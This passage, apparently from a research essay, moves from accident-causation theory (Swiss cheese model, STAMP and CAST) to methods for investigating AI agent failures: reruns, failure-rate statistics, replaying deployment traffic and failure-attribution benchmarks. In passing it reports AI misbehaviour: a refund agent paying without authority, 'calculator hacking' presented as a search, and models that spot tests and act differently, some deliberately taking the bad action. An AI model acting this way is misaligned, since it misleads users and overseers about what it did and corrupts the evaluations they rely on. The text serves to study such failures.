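One remedy is to list every factor that mattered. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, denies that root causes exist and says accidents result from multiple factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". If that were true of every factor, the but-for test could not rank them, because removing any one would have prevented the accident. Real lists are more mixed. Under ICAO's looser definition, a list can include both conditions that slightly changed the odds of an accident and conditions without which it would not have happened.

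A list also doesn't say how its items worked together. Suppose a report on a warehouse fire names a blocked sprinkler and a fire door that somebody had propped open. Perhaps a working sprinkler or a closed door would have been enough to contain the fire, in which case the building burned down only because both were defective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{blocked sprinkler} \wedge \text{open door}$$

Or perhaps the fire was so fierce that containing it required both, in which case either defect was enough to lose the building:

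$$\text{loss} = \text{blocked sprinkler} \vee \text{open door}$$

The list is the same in both cases, but the advice to the owner of a similar warehouse differs. In the first case, repairing one defect would prevent such a loss. In the second, the owner has to repair both, and the but-for test would identify neither defect as a cause, just as it identifies neither the match nor the lightning in Halpern's forest fire.

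Some factors also produce others. If the sprinkler was blocked because the owner had cancelled its maintenance contract, the cancellation and the blockage are two steps on one path, and counting them as separate factors exaggerates how many things went wrong. ATSB's definition partly addresses this problem. It counts factors that contributed through other factors, so the investigator has to work out at least some of the links, but it does not require the investigator to say whether the paths had to combine to cause the accident.

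### Reason's layers and holes

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. He once spooned cat food into a teapot because a hungry cat was howling at him while he made tea. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he went from studying slips to developing the Swiss cheese model, the best-known picture in accident investigation. In 1988 he compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry for years until they combine with something else to cause illness.

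James Reason distinguished two kinds of contribution to an accident. Active failures are unsafe acts by people at the front line, such as a nurse giving the wrong drug. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions built into the system, such as poor maintenance or inadequate training. He first called these latent errors, but changed the term on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. Reason thought safety work should concentrate on latent conditions because people can find them before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to predict.

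Wreathall also contributed the layers, based on the nuclear industry's practice of putting several independent protections between a hazard and the public. He drew them as overlapping planes in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in a simplified version of the model for medical readers in 2000. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, from a U.S. health agency, applies the model to surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second check in the operating room. The patient is harmed only if the error passes through a hole in every slice.

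This is more informative than a list because it assigns each factor to a defence and implies that every defence had to fail for the accident to happen. An accident can also happen without an active failure. Hopkins cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where no unsafe act by the crew contributed.

### Is the cheese a row of dominoes?

Leveson has called Reason's model another version of Heinrich's dominoes. Hopkins answers that a falling domino knocks over the next one, while the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one standing, which usually stops the accident. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, but an accident in Reason's model requires a hole in every barrier. Hopkins is right about this difference, which explains why accidents in well-defended systems are rare.

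Leveson's objection that the model assumes independent barriers is stronger. Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. Now suppose that on 1 per cent of days the maintenance crew is absent and each barrier fails half the time, while on other days each fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Each barrier still fails on about 1 per cent of days overall, but the probability that all three fail on the same day is

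$$0.01 \times 0.5^3 + 0.99 \times 0.005^3 \approx 0.00125$$

or about one day in 800. (The rates are invented.) Someone who inspected the barriers separately would see no difference between the two plants. Something similar happened on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. As Leveson describes, its blowout preventer had redundant components to make it very reliable, but the people in charge put off replacing its batteries under financial and time pressure.

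Hopkins concedes that barriers often depend on one another but says this is "not the fault of the model". That is a fair defence of the version in Reason's 1997 book, where a triangle beneath the barriers shows the organisational conditions that can weaken several of them. The familiar picture from 2000 is harder to defend this way because it has slices and an arrow but no way to show that several holes share a cause.

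The picture is also vague about what a hole is. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Most understood that a slice is a barrier and a hole is a failure, but only 30 per cent identified an active error as a hole. Half thought the arrow led to an error rather than an accident. Most agreed that fixing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding another barrier. Other critics say the model gives investigators no method for finding slices and holes in a real organisation. One group warned in 2004 that it could turn investigations into a witch-hunt for "latent offenders" even when the main factor was ordinary human error.

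Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model by arguing that critics attack only the 2000 picture and ignore Reason's other versions. A 1995 version included feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, which is close to the theory Leveson published in 2004. But Reason soon abandoned that version, so it does little to defend the one people use. Larouzee and Le Coze also call the model systemic because it includes senior managers. They suggest that critics have methods of their own to sell, but Reason sold consulting too.

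Reason admitted that no experiment could refute his model and said he never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze's best argument for the model is that its looseness helps engineers, managers and regulators discuss an accident using the same picture. That seems right for a meeting or a training course, but a formal finding needs to mean the same thing to all its readers, and Perneger's survey suggests that "a hole in the second layer" would not.

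### STAMP: when nothing broke

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, as operators restarted it after maintenance. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses the case to explain STAMP. The operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to prevent the explosion.

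Until the reactor and the connected vessel burst, every safety device had worked as its designers intended, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found none. The protection against liquid in the flare defeated another protection, the release of gas. Calling the design a hole in the barriers would not explain how a working barrier helped to cause the explosion.

Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact and does not belong to any single part. The same valve can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within its safety constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure, and an accident happens because the controls did not enforce those constraints. Broken parts are one reason controls fail to do so, and the theory therefore includes the chain of failures as a special case.

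A controller is anyone or anything that acts on a process to keep it within the constraints. It may be an operator, a computer, a manager or a regulator. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Leveson lists four ways in which control can become unsafe:

- The controller takes an action that leads to a hazard.
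- The controller does not take an action that safety requires.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A continuous action stops too soon or goes on too long.

At Moerdijk, the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot. This made sense given what they could see and what they believed, though it looks reckless in hindsight. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the control room did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and they expected alarms during a restart. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. A finding of "operator error" would have been narrowly accurate, but the next crew would have had the same instruments and the same belief.

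STAMP arranges controllers in a hierarchy, in which each level constrains the one below and receives feedback from it. Managers at Moerdijk had assigned operators who lacked the qualifications that the plant's safety report required. The operators had written the restart instructions themselves, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed, even though similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents and did a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

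### The five parts of a CAST analysis

CAST is an accident analysis procedure based on STAMP. Leveson set it out in her 2019 *CAST Handbook*, which the software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*.

1. **Assemble basic information.** The team draws the boundary of the system, describes the loss, and identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. It records the events without conclusions or blame, examines the physical equipment, and writes down questions for later. At Moerdijk, one question would be why the closed gas outlet had no automatic reset.
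2. **Model the safety control structure.** The team maps the controllers, actions and feedback that existed to control this hazard, from the equipment up to the regulator.
3. **Analyse each component in the loss.** For each controller the team describes its contribution to the accident, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted. The aim is to explain why each action seemed right at the time.
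4. **Identify flaws in the control structure as a whole.** These are problems that no single component can explain, such as poor coordination, safety culture, economic pressure, or changes over time. Shell's weak control over changes belongs here, because it affected the equipment, the catalyst and the procedures.
5. **Create an improvement programme.** The team recommends changes, assigns responsibility for them, sets priorities and schedules, and arranges feedback to check whether the changes worked.

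The questions a CAST analysis raises can be as valuable as its answers. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's finished report, which did not explain why the engineers had left the automatic control system without an emergency stop for restarts. Where such information was missing, she inserted the question that investigators could have asked while the people involved were still available. Raising these questions is probably CAST's clearest practical advantage over a template that records only what failed.

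### Leveson's case against a root or probable cause

Leveson calls the idea of a root cause "seductive" because it gives people an illusion of control. An organisation that fixes the named cause removes a symptom, and the underlying flaws lead to another accident elsewhere. In her view, major accidents almost always involve operators, managers, equipment design, safety culture and, in regulated industries, the regulator, so naming only a few causes leaves most of them unaddressed. She also argues that blame leads people to hide information, and that phrases like "she should have" rely on knowledge nobody had beforehand. Henderson summarises the handbook as saying that investigators should not settle for one root cause or a few "probable causes".

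In STAMP, Leveson gives every accident the same root cause, which is that the design or operation of the safety control structure was inadequate to prevent the loss. Because this cause cannot distinguish one accident from another, the useful content has to come from the details of the analysis.

Her argument is strong against findings that name a single cause. If Shell had only replaced the catalyst, it would have kept an outlet that could trap gas and a control system that gave operators little help during restarts. Her argument is weaker against probable cause findings like the one on the Washington collision, which listed many causes, most of them organisational. Her objection to blame is also weaker against accident bodies that already exclude blame from their purpose. Her remaining point is that a list of causes doesn't show how they interact. The Washington statement lists the route's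 design and the reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye as separate items, so readers need the full report to learn how each made the other more dangerous.

### What CAST costs and what it leaves open

*Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which invited more than 60 staff. Small groups applied CAST to two real events with an expert on hand, and participants noted that the official investigations had missed most of what the groups found. Participants needed supervised practice as well as reading and lectures to become proficient, and about a third could not attend every session. Teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results, but teams of that size are hard to staff in an organisation with many incidents and few investigators.

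All the participants said CAST would help the agency, but the trial included no independent check that the additional causes were correct or that acting on them would prevent accidents. John Thomas, who led the trial, has also written guides with Leveson to STPA, the companion method for finding hazards before an accident.

CAST also depends on the analyst. Thomas and colleagues report that some participants had trouble keeping the analysis at the right level of detail. More fundamentally, Rasmussen's stopping problem arises again when the team draws the boundary in the first part of the procedure. Leveson's control structure for Moerdijk extends up to the Dutch government, whose inspectors relied on companies to find their own shortcomings, partly because resources were limited. An analyst could go further and include the politicians who set the inspectors' budget. STAMP would allow that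 but provides no way to judge whether the extra level is worth the effort.

Missing controls make the problem harder because someone first has to invent the control and then judge whether it would have worked, whereas with a corroded plate an investigator only has to ask what would have happened if the plate had been sound. After almost any accident, an analyst can think of a rule, sensor or training course that might have prevented it. The conclusion that the controls were inadequate is therefore nearly impossible to refute, and Reason admitted that his own model has this problem.

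CAST also does not rank the causes it finds. A Joint Research Centre benchmarking exercise based on the Moerdijk explosion describes CAST's output as a comprehensive model of all the factors and how they interact. Such a model is a good basis for redesigning an organisation, but a plant manager who has to restart a similar reactor next week may need to know whether to retest the catalyst or change the gas outlet first. The fifth part of the procedure requires the team to set priorities but provides no measure for doing so.

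Leveson partly answers this by separating three levels of cause. The events that directly produced the loss are usually unique to one accident. The conditions behind them, such as a badly designed valve, apply to several. Systemic factors, such as poor control over changes, apply across an organisation or industry, so she expects correcting them to do the most good. This ranks causes by how widely they apply. It doesn't account for how much each one raised the risk of this explosion or how quickly anyone can fix it. Better control over changes might prevent more accidents over ten years than a new outlet would, but do almost nothing to make next week's restart safer.

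STAMP leaves this gap partly by design, because it defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. An investigator who wants to rank the repairs therefore has to estimate separately how much each would lower the chance of another accident. The NTSB did this for one item in the Washington collision when it simulated a newer alerting system. Such estimates are rare in accident reports because they require a system that investigators can rerun under changed conditions.

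## Rerunning the system to measure how often it fails

An investigator can rerun a language model agent with the same input many times. For example, they can give the refund agent the same conversation about the coffee machine a thousand times and count how often it pays under those conditions. Anyone with the same model and files can check the count, but it doesn't explain why the agent paid the customer who actually wrote in.

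### The procedure

The investigator first keeps the version of the system constant, including the weights, temperature, system prompt, tools and any software that chooses between models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that agents often call models "whose weights and routing change without notice". A rerun a week later may therefore test a different system under the same name.

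The investigator next restores what the agent had to work with. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating harmful acts by AI models, says this requires at least the transcript and a snapshot of the file system. The investigator also has to choose a restart point. Restarting just after retrieval has fetched the outdated returns page measures how often the agent pays once that page is in its input. Restarting from the customer's first message measures how often the agent pays when retrieval runs again and might fetch something else. Either rate can be useful, but the report has to state which one it gives.

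The investigator then runs the agent many times, each from a fresh copy of the files, because a refund paid in one run would change the next. A person or a program scores every run by a rule fixed in advance, such as "the tool paid more than $100 without human approval". The investigator reports $k$ failures in $n$ runs as a failure rate with an interval around it.

Restoring the system exactly does not always reproduce the failure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replayed 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems three times each, using software that compared each request with the recording and stopped the replay at any mismatch. All 1,608 replays matched the recorded history up to the failing step, but some of the failures did not recur.

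An investigator can also try too hard to reproduce a failure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) built 108 replications of reported incidents, and five models reproduced the harm in 57 of them. Other AI agents then diagnosed the remaining 51, adjusted the replications or switched to older and weaker models, and tried again until the harm appeared or they had nothing left to change. This raised the share reproduced to 89 per cent. That is decent evidence that most of the reports describe something that can happen, but a search that stops when it finds a failure can't measure how often failures occur. The comparison with control sessions is more informative. On each of five replications, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, caused harm in at least 5 of 10 incident sessions. It caused no harm in 100 control sessions.

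### Different outputs at temperature zero

An investigator often can't remove chance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

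The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three digits turns 1230 + 23.4 into 1250, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the order of the additions depends partly on the size of the batch. The probabilities for one user's next token therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one is more probable, and all the text after it may differ. Thinking Machines found that the calculations a model normally uses to produce text do not depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for the differences.

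The fix was to rewrite the low-level arithmetic routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

This matters most to an investigator who wants to replay one failure exactly, using the stored random numbers that Chatzi and colleagues recommend. On an ordinary server, the investigator would also have to recreate the load at the moment of the incident. An investigator measuring a failure rate can treat the rounding as another source of randomness, which many runs will average over if the server is about as busy as it was during the incident.

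### How many runs an investigator needs

Suppose the agent wrongly pays in 8 of 100 runs. The Clopper-Pearson method, the usual exact method, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 3.5 to 15 per cent. With 80 failures in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 6.4 to 9.9 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to harmful outputs.

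If no run fails, the estimated rate is zero, but the upper limit isn't. When the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Further runs without a failure lower that limit quickly. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts from samples, calculates that at a true rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 would contain no cases only about once in 23,000 tries.

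Comparing two conditions takes a separate calculation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The vague instruction in the retailer's prompt raised the rate of wrongful refunds from 1 to 8 per cent, a difference an investigator could detect with about 134 runs per condition. Distinguishing 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent takes roughly 10,600 runs per condition. In both cases the investigator should expect only about eleven failures in one condition and one in the other, so the comparison depends on the number of failures observed. The formula used to calculate these run counts relies on a normal approximation, which is poor at such small counts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with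 application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites emergency medicine researchers who gave the same warning in 1997 and recommended exact methods, which would require somewhat more runs here.

If a system fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 failures a day. But an investigator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

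### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a model to write a safe comparison of two secret codes, because an ordinary comparison can leak information through how long it takes. Two thousand runs of the original model and 2,000 of the fine-tuned one typically contained no failures, so nobody could tell from those runs whether the fine-tuning had helped, but a few hundred thousand runs showed that it had.

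Their less compute-intensive method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability. They exaggerate this reversal until failures become common, measure the failure rate of the altered model, and extrapolate back to the real one. With about 1,000 scored runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs the full token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, which an outside investigator of a commercial model will rarely get.

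Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more likely, collect $k$ answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the real and the altered model. A harmful answer that is 50 times more likely under the altered model counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the real model and devotes more of the runs to partial answers that seem to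 be heading towards the failure.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings of a request can change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A measured rate therefore applies only to the exact input tested. If the person investigating the refund retypes the customer's message from memory, the reruns may produce a very different failure rate than the original message would.

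### Forecasting the worst inputs

A developer also has to worry about inputs that nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a small set of test queries and measure each one's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

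$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

When the method used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the numbers of queries and models tested, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure the developer.

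These forecasts are useful, but being off by a factor of ten can mean 1,000 failures a day instead of 100. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, and mostly on the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. They also assumed that future queries will resemble past ones, but attackers adapt. An accident investigator would probably use the method mainly to judge whether the developer could have predicted from its own tests that an input this bad would turn up.

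### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic inputs are the ones users have already written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays them. Its researchers take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the results to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. They later check the forecasts by grading the new model's real conversations in the same way.

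OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts, made by replaying conversations, were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. Replaying conversations was better mainly where rates had changed a lot.

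Williams and colleagues found the source of the large errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model should have reproduced its own failure rates, and where it didn't, the replay setup caused the difference. Before changing any condition, an accident investigator should likewise rerun ordinary traffic and check whether it reproduces a known failure rate.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with OpenAI models. Their estimated failure rates were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related kinds of failure than for the rest. WildChat would be little help with the refund, because its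 conversations are mostly short chats without tools.

### What a rerun cannot restore

Once a company retires a model and its weights are out of reach, investigators can no longer rerun it. Testing its successor would only show how the successor behaves. Outsiders may lack access even while the model is running. The evaluation group METR, for example, lacked access to the main model in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

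Live services are harder to reproduce because websites, inventories and other people's accounts change by the minute, and rerunning an agent on the real ones could repeat the harm. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only services. A model that tried to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The replies produced with the aids looked real, but a plausible reply from a simulated refund tool could still differ from the one the real tool would have given.

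The model may also recognise a test and act differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1 per cent for replayed conversations. This result is the best argument for restoring the original context instead of writing a similar scenario.

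A model may recognise a test without the transcript showing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six open models they studied, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of it. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a new model because it mentioned being tested so often.

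It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when tested, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. Anthropic reported only modest effects for its model Claude Sonnet 5. Recognising a test can also raise the measured failure rate. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, some Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and took it on purpose. An investigator therefore can't assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

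Scorers also make mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. For example, a scorer might miss 10 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 1 per cent of good runs.

| True failure rate | Rate the scorer reports |
|---|---|
| 8% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

In the last row, about 99 per cent of the flagged runs are false alarms. People can recheck the flagged runs, but that won't find the failures the scorer missed. The refund is easy to score because the payment log shows whether money left the account. Deception is much harder to score, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders often need the model's written reasoning to identify its intent.

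### Is a propensity a cause?

Suppose the reruns establish that the agent wrongly pays 8 per cent of the time in this conversation. A sceptic would say that this explains nothing. "The agent paid because it tends to pay" looks as empty as the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Two agents could also share the same rate for different reasons, one because it relies on the outdated page and the other because it believes the customer, and they would need different repairs. The rate therefore still seems to need a cause.

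Investigators accept some tendencies as causes. If a ship's hull cracks in cold water, "the steel was brittle" is a useful finding even before anyone can explain the brittleness, because it predicts that other plates from the same batch will crack. An AI system's propensity to fail can be a useful finding in the same way if it predicts failures beyond the case in which someone measured it.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether an agent's mistake recurs on similar tasks. When an agent fails, for instance by forgetting to save its work, the software builds sibling tasks that differ in their details but allow the same mistake, and runs the agent on them. It classifies the mistake as the agent's behaviour if it recurs in a large enough share of the siblings, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. The idea is sound, but ProbeAgent schedules only three siblings for each new kind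 of failure. If the mistake recurs in none of the three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its recurrence rate is still 63 per cent, so a "task-specific" verdict has very little support.

For the refund, an investigator could vary the product, the retailer and the wording of the customer's claim. If the agent keeps treating unverified promises as permission, the investigator can reasonably name that tendency as a cause, and the recommendation should go to the developer, who can retrain the model. If the wrongful payments occur only with this retailer's prompt, the prompt is the more likely cause, and the 8 per cent is part of the evidence for that.

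The sceptic is right that a failure rate alone is not enough for a finding. The finding must also include the conditions under which the investigator measured the rate, and preferably a second rate measured with one condition changed.

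## Experiments that divide a failure among model, prompt, tools and user

Failure attribution is a research field that took shape around 2025. Its aim is to find which part of a system to repair. Researchers collect failed runs, label the agent, step or component responsible, and test whether software assigns the same labels. Some also rerun the failures with one part changed, which gives stronger evidence, but the answer still depends a good deal on rules the researchers choose.

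### Naming the agent and the step

Much of the later work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains records of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language model agents with different roles take turns working on a question. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and can last 130 steps.

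The task is to name the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Writing $\tau$ for the failed run and $\tau^{(t)}$ for the same run with step $t$ corrected, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

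This is the but-for test plus a rule for breaking ties. Three experts spent about 84 hours applying it by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, so their labels are careful opinions rather than experimental results. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, which acted as a judge (a model that assesses the work of other models). It used one of three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. The best method for identifying the decisive step was right in 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per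 cent for guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures, since each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for most of Magentic-One's failures.

### What the current scores measure

Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3 per cent for agents and 52.7 per cent for steps on the same 184 runs, slightly ahead of the 50.0 per cent for steps in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In DeFA, a model maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. Step 12 retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, step 16 left that film out of the comparison,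 and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the experts had.

Newer models explain part of the improvement. The 2025 halving method, run on three current models, finds the right step in 31 to 38 per cent of runs, and DeFA adds 12 to 21 percentage points. But even DeFA picks the wrong step in nearly half the runs. Current tools are good enough for triage, which ranks the steps worth investigating. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly distinguishes triage from a verdict, which needs enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it.

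DeFA does much better on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted one error at a known step in each run. It finds that step in up to 80.3 per cent of cases. However, planted errors can be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the planting procedure left the agent's reasoning blank after the error. Always picking the last step with any reasoning would be right in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels scored nearly 100 per cent, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Judges without such training lost at most 9 points, so this cue probably does not explain the score of DeFA, which prompts existing models.

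AFTraj, a second benchmark in the same audit, mixes planted errors with errors that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the current turn found 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. Accident investigators deal with natural errors, so a tool's score on planted errors is weak evidence that it will help them.

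The records matter as much as the tool. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When from such logs. They collected 220 new failures, with complete inputs and settings and a system that can be rerun. A diagnostic agent found the decisive step in 30 per cent of cases with the full record, but in only 17 per cent without the inputs and settings. When the agent could also rerun the system to test its diagnoses, it found the step in 33 per cent. Operators who may need to investigate a failure should therefore give priority to saving the inputs.

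### One failure, several defensible labels

Benchmarks also use different rules to decide which error caused a failure. Suppose the retailer had a second agent review refunds, and that agent approved the $480 payment for the coffee machine. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive error is the first agent's request, because it came earliest. Chen and colleagues would name the reviewer, because they treat a mistake as recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it fails to. When no single correction would rescue a run, *DCFA* (2026) selects the correction that would reduce the failure most.

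*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts independently read 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had helped cause the failure, rather than name a single one. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all these answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them.

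A single label can therefore make a reasonable diagnosis look wrong. Reruns can often settle factual disagreements between experts, such as whether correcting the third step would have made the run succeed, but not disagreements about how the agents should have worked. In one disagreement of the second kind, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code.

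In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than Who&When suggested. They asked each model several times and scored the combined ranking from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on runs by the hand-designed team, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, where guessing scored 0.31. Models can evidently find steps that experts consider plausible causes. This is a less demanding test than finding a step that changed the outcome, and the experts' marks can't be used to establish which steps did so either.

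### Letting the agent choose again

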